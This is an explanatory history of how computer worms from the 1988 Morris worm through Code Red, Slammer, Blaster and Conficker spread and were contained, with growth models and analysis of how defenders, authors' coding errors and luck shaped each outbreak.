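# Private actors and luck in containing WannaCry and other worms

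## How worms spread and what can stop them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to open or run it. The first widely known worm infected several thousand machines in 1988, when the internet was small. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours, according to *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues). In 2017, WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to an estimate repeated in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022).

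The people who contained outbreaks like these were often engineers at private companies, academics or volunteers, and no plan had given them the job. Some were helped by a mistake the worm's author had made in the code. Others happened to look at the right thing at the right time. Judging how much luck contributed requires some knowledge of how worms work, how fast they spread and who can interfere with them.

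### What an outbreak consists of

A worm gets into a computer through an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to make the computer do something its owner did not allow. The Slammer worm of January 2003 is one of the simplest examples. A single 404-byte message to a computer running Microsoft's database software overflowed a piece of memory and took over the machine. Microsoft had issued a patch, a software update that removes such a flaw, before the public knew about the flaw, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) note in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, but the worm still infected at least 75,000 machines.

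Slammer did nothing except spread. Many other worms install a program that waits for commands from a command server. A group of infected computers that one operator can control together is called a botnet. Operators use botnets to send spam, for instance, or to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Early botnets often received their commands through a chat server, and Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012) observe in *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* that these botnets were easy to shut down once somebody had identified the server.

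An operator who expects to lose servers can have the infected machines look for a domain name instead. This is a readable name, such as example.com, that the network translates into a machine's numerical address. The operator can then move to a new server and keep the name, but has to register it. A registry runs all internet names under one ending (the US company Verisign runs .com). The glossary of the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines a registrar as a go-between for the registry and the customer.

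Whoever controls the name therefore decides where the infected machines' traffic goes. Defenders who control it can point it at a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the traffic in the attacker's place. The non-profit Shadowserver has recently sinkholed nearly three million devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet, according to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre. A sinkhole also produces a list of victims, because few machines other than infected ones have a reason to contact it, though Shadowserver's *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* says that researchers and occasional web crawlers do too.

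A kill switch is a condition that makes a program stop. WannaCry stopped if it received an answer from one particular internet address. Finding a kill switch usually takes reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code (the instructions the processor runs) without the programmer's source code. Two employees of the security company eEye reverse-engineered Code Red in July 2001.

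### Why hours matter

Random-scanning worms such as Code Red and Slammer try internet addresses at random until they hit a vulnerable machine. Their growth roughly follows an equation that epidemiologists already used for infectious disease:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, and N is the number of machines that have the flaw. The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per hour. Lecture slides from ICIR, a Berkeley centre for internet research, give an example in which each infected machine tries 250 addresses per unit of time and 2% of addresses have a vulnerable server behind them, so β is 5. Only the fraction 1 − I/N of those five machines is not yet infected, so when half the vulnerable machines have the worm, the same 250 tries produce 2.5 new infections.

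The solution is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve:

I/N = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

T is the time when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, the number of infections grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/β. Well after T, the curve is flat because the vulnerable machines are already infected.

Suppose a worm has infected ten machines and the number doubles every hour, while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected. After ten hours, 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 machines are infected. If somebody stops the worm two hours earlier, the count is 2,560, a quarter as many.

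Real worms have left less time to respond. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the curve to the Code Red probes arriving at one organisation's network and got a β of 1.8 per hour. That implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, whereas *Slammer Worm Dissection* gives 37 minutes for the same worm, so both figures are rough. At 1.8 per hour, stopping the worm two hours earlier during the exponential phase reduces the number of infected machines by a factor of about 37. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, stopping it one minute earlier reduces the number by a factor of more than 100.

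The equation also gives a rough deadline for containing a worm, which reaches a large share of its victims in about (1/β) ln N. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* puts this time at about seven hours for Code Red. Responding quickly helps very little after the deadline has passed. Many sites began blocking Slammer within an hour, but the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in its first ten minutes. The blocking relieved the congested networks but did not limit the spread.

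All this describes an average worm, and a particular outbreak can differ considerably. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, and in 95 of the 100 runs it had infected no more than 80%. The runs varied because a worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines in its first guesses gains a lead and keeps it. The equation also assumes that infected machines attack at a steady rate. When Chernikova and colleagues compared several models with 15 recorded WannaCry infections in a test network, they found that machines often stopped attacking for a while and then resumed, and that a model with a dormant state fitted better than the simple one. The equation is therefore useful for estimating orders of magnitude, but not for calculating how many machines a particular rescuer saved.

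### Where a worm can be stopped

There are five places to intervene, and different people control each of them.

| Point of intervention | Effect | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fewer machines are vulnerable, so N and β both fall | The software maker writes the patch; each machine's owner installs it |
| Blocking the network path | The worm's messages do not arrive | Internet providers, and organisations that run their own firewalls |
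| Cutting the worm off from its operator | Infected machines get no orders | Registries, registrars and hosting companies, sometimes under a court order |
| Using an error in the code | Depends on the error | Whoever finds it, until the author corrects it |
| Cleaning infected machines | Fewer machines spread the worm or obey orders | The owners, often after a warning from their internet provider |

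Patching works best before the worm exists. During the Code Red outbreak, most owners took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and thousands had still not done so six weeks later. Even this slow patching lowered the worm's growth rate. Code Red went dormant on 19 July 2001 and resumed on 1 August, when Staniford and colleagues measured a growth rate (β) of about 0.7. Because the code was the same, they concluded that fewer than 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July.

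Of the five, only blocking has much hope of stopping a fast worm by reacting quickly, and Moore and colleagues calculated how quickly defenders have to react. One method drops all traffic from addresses known to be infected. To hold a worm like Code Red to 1% of vulnerable machines over a day, every network has to block each newly infected address within 20 minutes. The other method drops any message that contains the worm's recognisable code. Defenders then have two hours, because one description of the code covers every copy, wherever it comes from. Against a worm that probes ten times as fast, holding infections to even 10% requires a reaction within 3 minutes by the first method or 18 minutes by the second.

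Those figures assume that every network takes part. Realistically, only some would, and the result then depends heavily on which ones. When three quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the simulated worm still infected over a quarter of its targets. When the 40 largest internet providers did the filtering, it infected fewer than 5%. Most paths across the internet run through a few big networks, so a few dozen companies could do more to stop a worm than thousands of their customers. Filtering also works better when the worm's traffic is easy to separate from other traffic. Slammer used a network port that almost nothing important depended on. If it had used the port for domain name lookups, blocking that port might have done more damage than the worm.

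Cutting off the operator is slower and relies more on legal measures. Ullrich (2013), in *Am I Sending Traffic to a "Sinkhole"?*, describes the usual course, in which someone discovers a malicious domain name and the registrar agrees to redirect it. Microsoft has also sought court orders to take over domain names. These measures don't remove the worm or stop it from copying itself, and they don't work against a worm like Slammer, which receives no commands. Some operators have adapted by passing commands directly between infected machines, and others by constantly changing domain names, as with Conficker, which used a new list every day.

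Errors in the worm's code are the only item on the list that nobody can arrange in advance. They can do more to stop a worm than all the other items combined, but the worm's author can read the public analyses and release a corrected version overnight.

The remaining option is to clean infected machines, which is rarely routine. Livingood and colleagues, who worked for the US internet provider Comcast, point out that providers are unusually well placed to notice infections and tell the affected customers. They also warn that removal often fails, and that the only generally reliable cure is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything, though even that is sometimes not enough. A working group of CSRIC III (2012), a US government advisory council on communications, had the task of proposing voluntary practices to address the problem.

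Private companies hold most of these controls, and governments mainly gain use of them by asking the companies, going to court or seizing equipment. The controls are old. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that the defences that work against even the fastest attacks are not particularly novel and do not need AI.

### Luck, habit and a test

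When people say that luck stopped a worm, they may mean several things. One is author error, a mistake or weakness in the worm itself that defenders could use or that limited its harm. For example, the first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, started its random number generator from a fixed value, so every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and attacked machines that other copies had already tried. As a result, it grew linearly instead of exponentially and did not spread widely.

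A chance discovery is one made by someone who was not assigned to look for it. A weakness may be visible to anyone who reads the code, but someone has to notice it in time for it to help.

Defenders sometimes benefit from lucky timing. *Modeling Worm Spread*, a set of slides from ICIR, credits the clean-up of 80% of Code Red II to the arrival of another worm, Blaster. Code Red II used the same flaw as Code Red but was otherwise unrelated to it. Presumably the Blaster outbreak pushed owners to fix machines they had neglected.

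Routine work can make a lucky find likely. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes Hutchins's routine. He looked for unregistered or expired domain names that active botnets were trying to contact, registered them and pointed them at a sinkhole. He used the traffic to map the infections and notify victims. Then he reverse engineered the malware to look for a weakness that would let him take control or stop the spread. He had registered several thousand domains this way in the year before WannaCry. Given that routine, it is not very surprising that he registered the WannaCry domain, though the effect of registering it could still surprise him.

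A little arithmetic shows why habit changes the picture. Say one researcher has a 1 in 20 chance of spotting a given weakness on the first day. If that researcher is the only one looking, a find is a stroke of luck. If fifty are looking independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Whoever gets there first will still feel lucky, and will be, but the find itself was close to certain. (Real researchers share samples and read each other's posts, so their chances are not truly independent.)

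A good story about a lucky rescuer therefore shows very little about how much the luck mattered. The useful test is to ask who else would have stopped the worm without this person or error, and when. The growth equation can then be used to estimate the effect of the delay. If the next person would have acted two hours later, and the worm was doubling every hour, the first person's luck kept the number of infected machines to a quarter of what it would have been. If the worm had already run out of machines to infect, the luck made almost no difference.

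The effect of a mistake in a worm's code usually has to be guessed, but two versions of Code Red allow a nearly direct comparison. On 19 July, six days after the flawed version appeared, a second version began to spread with the random number generator fixed and little else changed. Nobody stopped it before it had infected most of the servers it would ever reach. A date check in its own code then halted its spread at midnight Universal Time. The mistake in the first version had delayed the large outbreak by six days. The date check saved few machines that night, but it gave owners until 1 August to patch, and more than half of the vulnerable machines had been fixed by the time the worm started spreading again.

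## Early worms, their authors' mistakes and the first response centre, 1988 to 2004

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the first worm to disrupt the internet. It appeared on 2 November 1988, when the network had about 60,000 computers. Nobody had the job of dealing with worms. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that each site looked after its own security, more than 500 networks each had their own managers, and no organisation was responsible for the whole internet.

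### The Morris worm

The worm attacked Sun 3 and VAX computers running a version of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it got in. The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging option that let a tester address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and many sites had left it on. A service called finger, which looked up information about users, copied incoming text into a 512-byte space without checking the length. The worm sent it 536 bytes, and the surplus overwrote the memory that determined what the processor would run next. Once inside a machine, the worm guessed passwords by trying variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that it broke more than half of their passwords. It also used administrators' lists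 of machines whose users could log in without a password.

Whichever route worked, the worm first sent a 99-line program. The victim's machine compiled this program, which then fetched the rest of the worm.

A worm that keeps infecting the same machine will slow it down until somebody notices. Morris's worm therefore looked for other copies of itself, and when it found one, one of the two was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven skipped this check and never quit. Spafford suggests this exception may have been a precaution against defenders, who could otherwise have run a fake copy to make the real ones stop.

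Even at one in seven, permanent copies accumulated. A machine in the physics department of the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, more than 30 permanent copies would have been running on it by morning. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes further faults in the check. Copies that started within a few seconds of each other could fail to detect each other, and a copy that was due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. On a busy machine the exchange between copies could time out and neither would quit, so an overloaded machine tended to become more overloaded. At the University of Utah the number of programs waiting for the processor, normally below 10, reached 100 within an hour or so. Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight.

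That overload led people to the worm. Two administrators at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after 10 p.m., about five hours after the release. By 5 a.m. their group had a partial fix for sendmail and good advice, which was to rename the compiler so that the worm could not build itself. That evening, people at Purdue University found an even simpler defence. The worm needed to create a file called "sh" in a particular folder, and it failed if a folder of that name was already there. Groups at MIT and Berkeley worked through Thursday night to turn the worm back into readable source code, and both finished on Friday morning. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening.

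The finger flaw took longest to explain. Spafford's chronology of Thursday 3 November, in Eastern time, lists who understood it and what happened to their discovery.

| Time | Who knew | What happened to the news |
|---|---|---|
| 03:34 | Andy Sudduth, Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned | He posted an anonymous warning, which got stuck on the way |
| 08:07 | Edward Wang, Berkeley | Colleagues did not read his email for over 12 hours |
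| 18:00 | Mike Spitzer and Mike Rowan, Purdue | A mail error kept their explanation from leaving Purdue |
| 19:00 | Bill Sommerfeld, MIT | He telephoned Berkeley, but nobody posted it |
| 19:37 | Tim Becker, University of Rochester | His description reached the main mailing list |

Sudduth got his information from the worm's author, and the MIT group had some hints from Berkeley, so the five discoveries were not all independent. Still, no single person was indispensable. Without Becker, a description would have gone out about five hours later, when Sommerfeld mailed his own. Enough people were able to solve the problem, but they lacked a reliable way to share what they knew.

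Sudduth's warning is the best illustration. It gave three precautions, including one against the finger attack, which no defender had yet worked out. He said afterwards that he had posted anonymously because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew. According to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reprint, the message reached a relay machine at 3:47 on Thursday morning and the mailing list's computer at 2:23 on Saturday morning, nearly 47 hours later, when the outbreak was over. Their text gives the delay as 20 hours, apparently because they overlooked a change of date. If the message had arrived promptly, administrators would have learned about the finger attack some sixteen hours before Becker told them, and many would have avoided cleaning machines that the worm then reinfected. Prompt delivery would not have prevented the outbreak, because the worm had already reached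 Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Princeton and many other sites when Sudduth wrote.

The defenders caused some of this trouble themselves. Many sites switched off mail when they learned that the worm spread through the mail program. This blocked the instructions for removing the worm, while the worm could still get in by other routes. Eichin and Rochlis call switching off mail a serious mistake. The Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the research network and the unclassified military network for almost a day. Sites that disconnected completely were safe but received no information, and some had not reconnected three weeks later.

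The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is poorly supported. MIT staff told a television crew on the Thursday night that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines had the worm, an estimate Eichin and Rochlis later called a pure guess. Reporters got 6,000 by applying the same 10% to the whole internet. GAO cites a Harvard researcher who asked around and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of machines fits that range better than the 10% does.

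Defenders were lucky in 1988 that the worm's reinfection check failed, which made the worm easy to notice, though the same error did most of the damage. With a working check, the worm would have been much harder to notice and would have spread only a little more slowly, since a machine with several copies attacks faster. The worm also caused odd error messages in system logs, and a researcher at MIT spotted its strange connection attempts before dawn, so discovery within days instead of hours seems a reasonable guess. How much the delay would have mattered depends on what the worm did in the meantime, and this one contained no code to damage anything. Experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. Morris chose not to include such code, and defenders had no influence over that choice.

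### The first response centre

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting in Baltimore about the worm. Eichin and Rochlis heard of it indirectly at two in the morning and caught a plane at seven. The participants concluded that university researchers had analysed and removed the worm and that US government staff had played a small part. According to Spafford, they credited the quick recovery almost entirely to the "old-boy" network of Unix experts. The participants recommended setting up a permanent crisis centre that people could call.

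Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team later became the CERT Coordination Center. GAO dates the founding to mid-November 1988, but Spafford says a break-in on 29 November prompted it.

CERT began with five people and more than 100 outside specialists who had agreed to take calls about their subjects. It could make recommendations but not give orders. In effect, DARPA was paying a small staff to keep a list of telephone numbers for the informal network that had beaten the worm. This was a sensible response, because if there had been a central office to call during the outbreak, Wang's discovery might not have sat unread for a day, and administrators who received contradictory advice could have asked which fix to trust. Staff at Los Alamos, a government laboratory with no Unix expert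 on site, had been unable to tell.

The arrangement left gaps. Spafford understood that CERT would handle emergencies only on the research and military networks and that other networks would need their own teams, though DARPA told GAO that the centre was for all research users. He also wanted a way to send warnings without the internet, since the network would probably be in trouble when people most needed it. A coordinator also could not make anyone install a patch. Several people had told Berkeley about the dangerous sendmail option years before Morris used it, but it was still on by default in the next release.

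Sector bodies called ISACs formed alongside CERT after a 1998 US presidential directive. When the next very large worm spread in 2001, a private company did the decisive analysis.

### Code Red

Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft's software. The security company eEye had published the flaw that the worm exploited on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June. *Code-Red* (2002), by Moore, Shannon and claffy, uses measurements to date the worm's start to 12 July, a day earlier than some accounts do.

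The first version spread slowly because its random number generator used fixed starting values, or seeds. Each copy ran a hundred searches at once, each from a different seed, but all copies used the same hundred seeds.

The error also made the worm unusually easy to observe. Moore and colleagues were monitoring a block of some 17 million addresses with no vulnerable machines. Every newly infected computer probed the same 23 addresses in that block within fifteen minutes, so the researchers could quickly recognise each new victim. They reconstructed the number generator from the worm's code and got the same 23 addresses. The first three computers to probe those addresses, in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Atlanta and Foshan in southern China, were not on any of the worm's lists, which suggests that somebody had infected them by hand.

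A server near the start of the lists would have received a probe from every infected machine. This may be why Ken Eichman, a security engineer at Chemical Abstracts Service, noticed the worm on its first day. According to *The Code Red Worm*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, he counted 611 attacks from 27 computers on 12 July and more than 1,000 attacking computers by that Saturday. The discovery counts as chance because no plan had assigned him to look for a new worm, but the worm's author had made it likely that somebody in his position would see it. By 18 July, eEye's analysts knew that infected servers would stop spreading the worm at midnight Universal Time on the 19th and start flooding the White House website.

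On the morning of 19 July a version with a properly random seed appeared. The column mentions a suspicion that eEye's published analysis had helped someone correct the mistake. The timing fits but is weak evidence, since anyone with an infected server had a copy of the code. At its peak, around midday in Washington, the new version was infecting 2,000 machines a minute. The federal government's response centre sent agencies an advisory from CERT that afternoon. Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001) notes that the official warnings came well after many warnings from private organisations.

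If Code Red had had a working seed from the start, its large outbreak would presumably have come on 12 July, sixteen days after the patch instead of twenty-three, when somewhat more servers would have been vulnerable. The worm would also have had a week to spread before its programmed stop, but it needed only about fourteen hours to reach most of its targets, so the extra days would have mattered less than one might expect. If eEye had needed the same five or six days, the White House would still have had time to prepare. The error gave defenders an extra week, but most owners did not patch during that time.

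#### The White House address

The worm's author had targeted the White House site by its IP address, 198.137.240.91, instead of its domain name. The site also had a second address, ending in 92. Nextgov found that the domain name now led only to the second address, and GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001) reports that the change came with plenty of warning. Visitors who typed the name noticed nothing, while the infected servers kept attacking the old address.

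Accounts of the details differ. Scientific American's *Code Red* (2001) quotes Jimmy Kuo, a security researcher who helped the White House, as saying that the White House had turned off one of two servers and sent all requests to the other. Ryan, a contributor to the Bugtraq security mailing list, wrote that evening that the site's internet provider had blocked the one address at the points where its network met other providers' networks. The measures would have worked well together, because changing the address kept the site reachable and the block kept the leftover connection attempts away from the White House's own network.

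A flood aimed at the site's domain name would have been harder to avoid, because infected servers would have looked up the new address and sent the traffic there. The White House might then have had to take the site offline or find a provider that could filter the traffic. The column repeats an estimate of 400 megabytes from each of more than 359,000 machines, or about 144 terabytes, a very large amount in 2001. This second mistake in the worm therefore probably saved a prominent website from an outage of hours or days. Owners of infected servers still had to clean them.

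#### How much time the pause bought

The growth rates that Staniford and colleagues measured imply that well over half of the vulnerable machines could no longer be infected by 1 August, after a pause of twelve days. Moore and colleagues found slower progress when they tested 10,000 of the previously infected addresses every day. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage and a joint warning from Microsoft and the FBI. It stood at 32% when the worm returned, and only then climbed to 64%. The second outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, roughly three quarters of the July total. Some owners may have switched off or shielded their servers without patching them, which would explain part of the difference between the two studies. Even so, the pause seems to have helped less than the growth rates alone suggest. Patching also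 varied widely by country, with 60% of the infected machines in the United States patched by 14 August and 13% of those in China.

Moore and colleagues also found that counting addresses over more than a day can considerably exaggerate a worm's size. In the first half of August they saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected machine can be counted many times.

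### Slammer

Moore and colleagues put the start of Slammer shortly before 05:30 Universal Time (00:30 in New York) on Saturday 25 January 2003. The worm infected most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, which left no time for a warning. When the researchers announced their results, they wrote that the number of infected machines was probably well above their minimum of 75,000.

Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single message that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its processor and connection allowed. At one doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds, but it took longer because it filled the networks it was using. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second,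 and many links had no capacity left.

Like Code Red, Slammer had a faulty random number generator, but only Code Red's fault protected anyone. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported two bugs in Slammer that made it harder to estimate the number of victims but "did not slow the spread of the worm". Each copy of Slammer could reach only some of the internet's addresses, but the copies started from different values and together reached nearly all of them. Code Red's copies all started from the same values, so they tried the same addresses.

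Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, judged the human response ineffective because the worm had spread too fast. Network operators filtered traffic, but this only relieved the congestion. Owners could have installed the patch at any time in the six months before the outbreak.

The harm was limited because Slammer carried no destructive code. The congestion it caused still contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, but Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. No defender can take credit for this luck or plan on it, since it depended entirely on what the author wanted. A worm that erases a disk immediately also destroys its own means of spreading, so a destructive Slammer would have needed to wait, though ten minutes would have been enough. Tens of thousands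 of organisations might then have spent the weekend rebuilding databases from whatever backups they had.

In March 2004 the Witty worm, which attacked security products from the company Internet Security Systems, alternated between spreading and writing random data over parts of its victims' disks.

### Blaster and Welchia

Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003 among home and office computers running Windows. Microsoft had published a patch on 16 July. The worm's exploit depended on the version of Windows, and the worm had to guess which one it was attacking. It often guessed wrong, which crashed a service that Windows needed and made the computer restart. The repeated restarts showed many owners that something was wrong, but also made it difficult to download the patch.

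From 16 August, infected machines were due to flood windowsupdate.com, presumably to stop people from getting the patch. Moving the site to a new IP address, as the White House had done, would have failed because the code targeted the domain name, so the infected machines would have followed the site.

But the author had picked the wrong name, one that only forwarded visitors to windowsupdate.microsoft.com, where Windows fetched its updates. Microsoft withdrew the forwarding name the day before the attack, so infected machines that looked it up found no usable address to flood. Windows continued to update itself through the other name.

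If Blaster had attacked the longer name, Microsoft could not have abandoned that name without cutting off the computers that used it to get patches. It would probably have had to spread the site over enough servers to absorb the traffic. Microsoft had the money and engineers to do that, so a complete failure of the update service seems unlikely, but patching might well have slowed for several days while the worm was still spreading. As before, the author's error protected a website but left the infected machines infected.

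On 18 August a worm called Welchia, or Nachi, began to enter computers through the same flaw as Blaster, and through an older flaw in Microsoft's web server. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect. It was programmed to delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004.

Welchia patched computers without waiting for their owners, which had some appeal because the Code Red survey had shown how slowly owners patch. It also caused a second outbreak on top of Blaster's. Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a short test message to see whether a computer was there, and when many machines inside one organisation were infected, these messages overloaded its network. Air Canada had trouble with check-in and its call centres, and the shared network of the US Navy and Marine Corps slowed badly. An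 organisation that had removed Blaster but missed a few machines could suffer as much from Welchia as from Blaster.

Welchia's author could not have tested the patch with the software on each victim's computer, or known which computers could safely restart without notice. He or she also had no obvious way to recall the worm when networks began to fail. Microsoft's measure a few days earlier carried far less risk, because the company had changed only a name it owned and could have restored it within hours.

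Microsoft had already averted the flood when Welchia appeared. Without Welchia, more home computers would have kept Blaster for longer, and some would have remained open to the next worm that used the flaw. But the owners, Microsoft and the internet providers could have reduced both problems gradually by patching and contacting customers, whereas the networks that Welchia congested needed immediate work from administrators who were still dealing with Blaster.

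## Conficker and the volunteer group that contained it, 2008 to 2010

Conficker began to spread on 20 November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers within a few months. Every infected machine regularly looked for a file from the worm's author, and that file could contain anything. Unlike Code Red and Blaster, Conficker had no target written into its code. By 2010 the defenders still did not know who the author was or whether there was more than one.

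To keep the worm's author from using these machines, defenders had to block a new list of domain names every day for as long as the infections lasted. No agency was responsible for this work, and an informal group of software companies, registries, academics and volunteers took it on. The group became known as the Conficker Working Group. The fullest account of its work is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

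### The worm and its lists of names

Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker used on 23 October 2008, ahead of its monthly update, because attackers were already exploiting the flaw and a worm could use it too. The patch came out on the last day of a meeting of botnet specialists near Washington, and attendees agreed to keep watch. The worm that appeared four weeks later was easy to detect. For most of 20 November, sensors at SRI International, a research institute in California, picked up about 3,000 infected computers an hour, little more than the usual background from older malware. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000 an hour. Early notice did not help owners who had not patched, and in January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

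Each infected machine got the date from a large public website such as Google or Baidu and fed it into a number generator to produce a list of meaningless domain names, a method called a domain generation algorithm. Machines with the same variant of the worm produced the same list on the same day. The worm's author could compute the list too, register one of the names ahead of time and put a file there. Defenders who had reverse engineered the worm could also compute the list, but only with an exact copy of the generator. In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) describe compiling their copy with a different maths library, which rounded one logarithm slightly differently. After a few hundred steps, the program was producing the wrong names.

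The author released three main variants in under four months.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | 20 November 2008 | 29 December 2008 | 5 March 2009 |
| Names generated per day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 |
| Endings | .com, .net, .org, .info, .biz | The same five plus .cn, .ws and .cc | 110 national endings |
| Names each machine tried | All 250, every three hours | All 250, every two hours | 500 picked at random, once a day |
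| Other ways to get an update | None found | From another infected machine that attacked it | Peer-to-peer network |

Variant B also copied itself to USB sticks and guessed weak passwords, so it reached computers that A could not, including some inside the US government. The variant letters in the table are SRI's. Microsoft used C for an intermediate version from mid-February that SRI called B++, which is probably why some accounts date variant C to February.

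The author had also made sure that nobody else could take over the botnet. Infected machines threw away any file without a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key could produce. Defenders who controlled a domain name therefore could not use it to send out a removal program. Leder and Werner considered the signatures practically impossible to forge. Variant B used MD6, a method of computing a file's fingerprint that researchers at MIT had published only weeks earlier, and the published code had a memory error that for a while looked like a way in. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, found the same error in variant B but could not use it to take control of a machine. Variant C contained the MIT group's own correction.

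### What one missed name could do

A machine infected with Conficker A or B tried all 250 domain names on its daily list. If defenders missed one and the worm's author registered it, every machine running that variant could download the author's file that day, as long as it was online.

A C machine made 500 random picks from a list of 50,000. If defenders missed m names and the author registered all of them, the chance that a given machine would find at least one that day was

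P = 1 − (1 − m/50,000)^500

If defenders missed one of variant C's names, an infected machine had about a 1% chance of trying it that day. If they missed 100, the chance that it would try at least one was about 63%. A single slip was much less dangerous with variant C than with A or B, but slips were likely to be more common on a list 200 times as long. Missing 100 of 50,000 names is an error rate of 0.2%, which for variant A's 250 daily names would mean missing one every two days on average.

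The number of national endings was a bigger problem. Variant C chose each name's ending at random from 116 (a few countries had two), so each ending got about 431 names a day. A machine that picked 500 names would try about four under any given ending, and the chance of trying at least one was 1 − (115/116)^500, or about 99%. If a single registry refused to help, the author could register the 431 names under its ending and reach nearly every C machine in a day.

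The author could also reach C machines without using a domain name, because the machines searched the internet for each other and passed signed files along directly. Each machine used another machine's IP address to calculate which network ports that machine would be listening on, so it needed no initial list of contacts. A file placed on a few machines could spread to the rest. Some members of the working group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a diversion to keep defenders busy.

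Blocking domain names was still worthwhile, mainly because of the older variants. Several million machines had A or B, and A at least had no known source of updates except its list of names. If the group missed a name, the author could use it to upgrade those machines to C, and blocking names would no longer cut them off.

### From hand registration to a fee waiver

Defenders had only recently begun registering a botnet's domain names before its operator could, and a prominent attempt had just failed. Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of 2008, lost its control servers that November when they went offline at the hosting company McColo. The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft, Verisign and others, then registered the names that Srizbi's machines would look for next. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could not afford to continue and the operators regained control.

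A company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day for Conficker variants A and B at its own expense. Even at an illustrative price of one dollar a name, that comes to $182,500 a year, and variant C's list would have cost more than $18 million. Symantec, Kaspersky, Microsoft and the registrar eNom contributed some money. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the registry operator Neustar saw that the arrangement was "fundamentally unsustainable" and depended too much on one person.

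Microsoft's T.J. Campana asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran .biz, to help block Conficker's .biz domain names. Joffe then asked ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, to waive its mandatory fee. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed, and later waived the fees for all Conficker names. Most registrars that worked with the group did not charge for registrations either.

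The plan came together on 3 February 2009 at an ICANN conference in Atlanta on threats to the domain name system, which had not been organised with Conficker in mind. ICANN's senior managers and lawyers were there, along with Microsoft, several security researchers and an FBI agent. Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, the three companies that ran all five of the domain endings variant A used, also attended. These registries volunteered to block the names directly, so nobody had to keep buying them one at a time.

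The timing of the conference was lucky, but the group would probably have formed without it. Support Intelligence had contacted ICANN on 28 January, and on the same day Shadowserver set up a mailing list for people working on Conficker. Microsoft had briefed Neustar by the end of the month. These people would presumably have reached a similar agreement by telephone within days or weeks. A delay of weeks could still have done harm, because Support Intelligence might have run out of money, as FireEye had, and variant C was only a month away. It helped more that the worm's author had chosen domain endings that three American-based companies controlled.

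Because variant B used .cn domains, the group also needed China's help. Members expected this to be difficult and prepared the request carefully, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that China even took over domain names that already had owners, without checking them first. China kept the resulting traffic on its own sinkhole, and the exchange of data between China and the United States became a point of conflict in the group.

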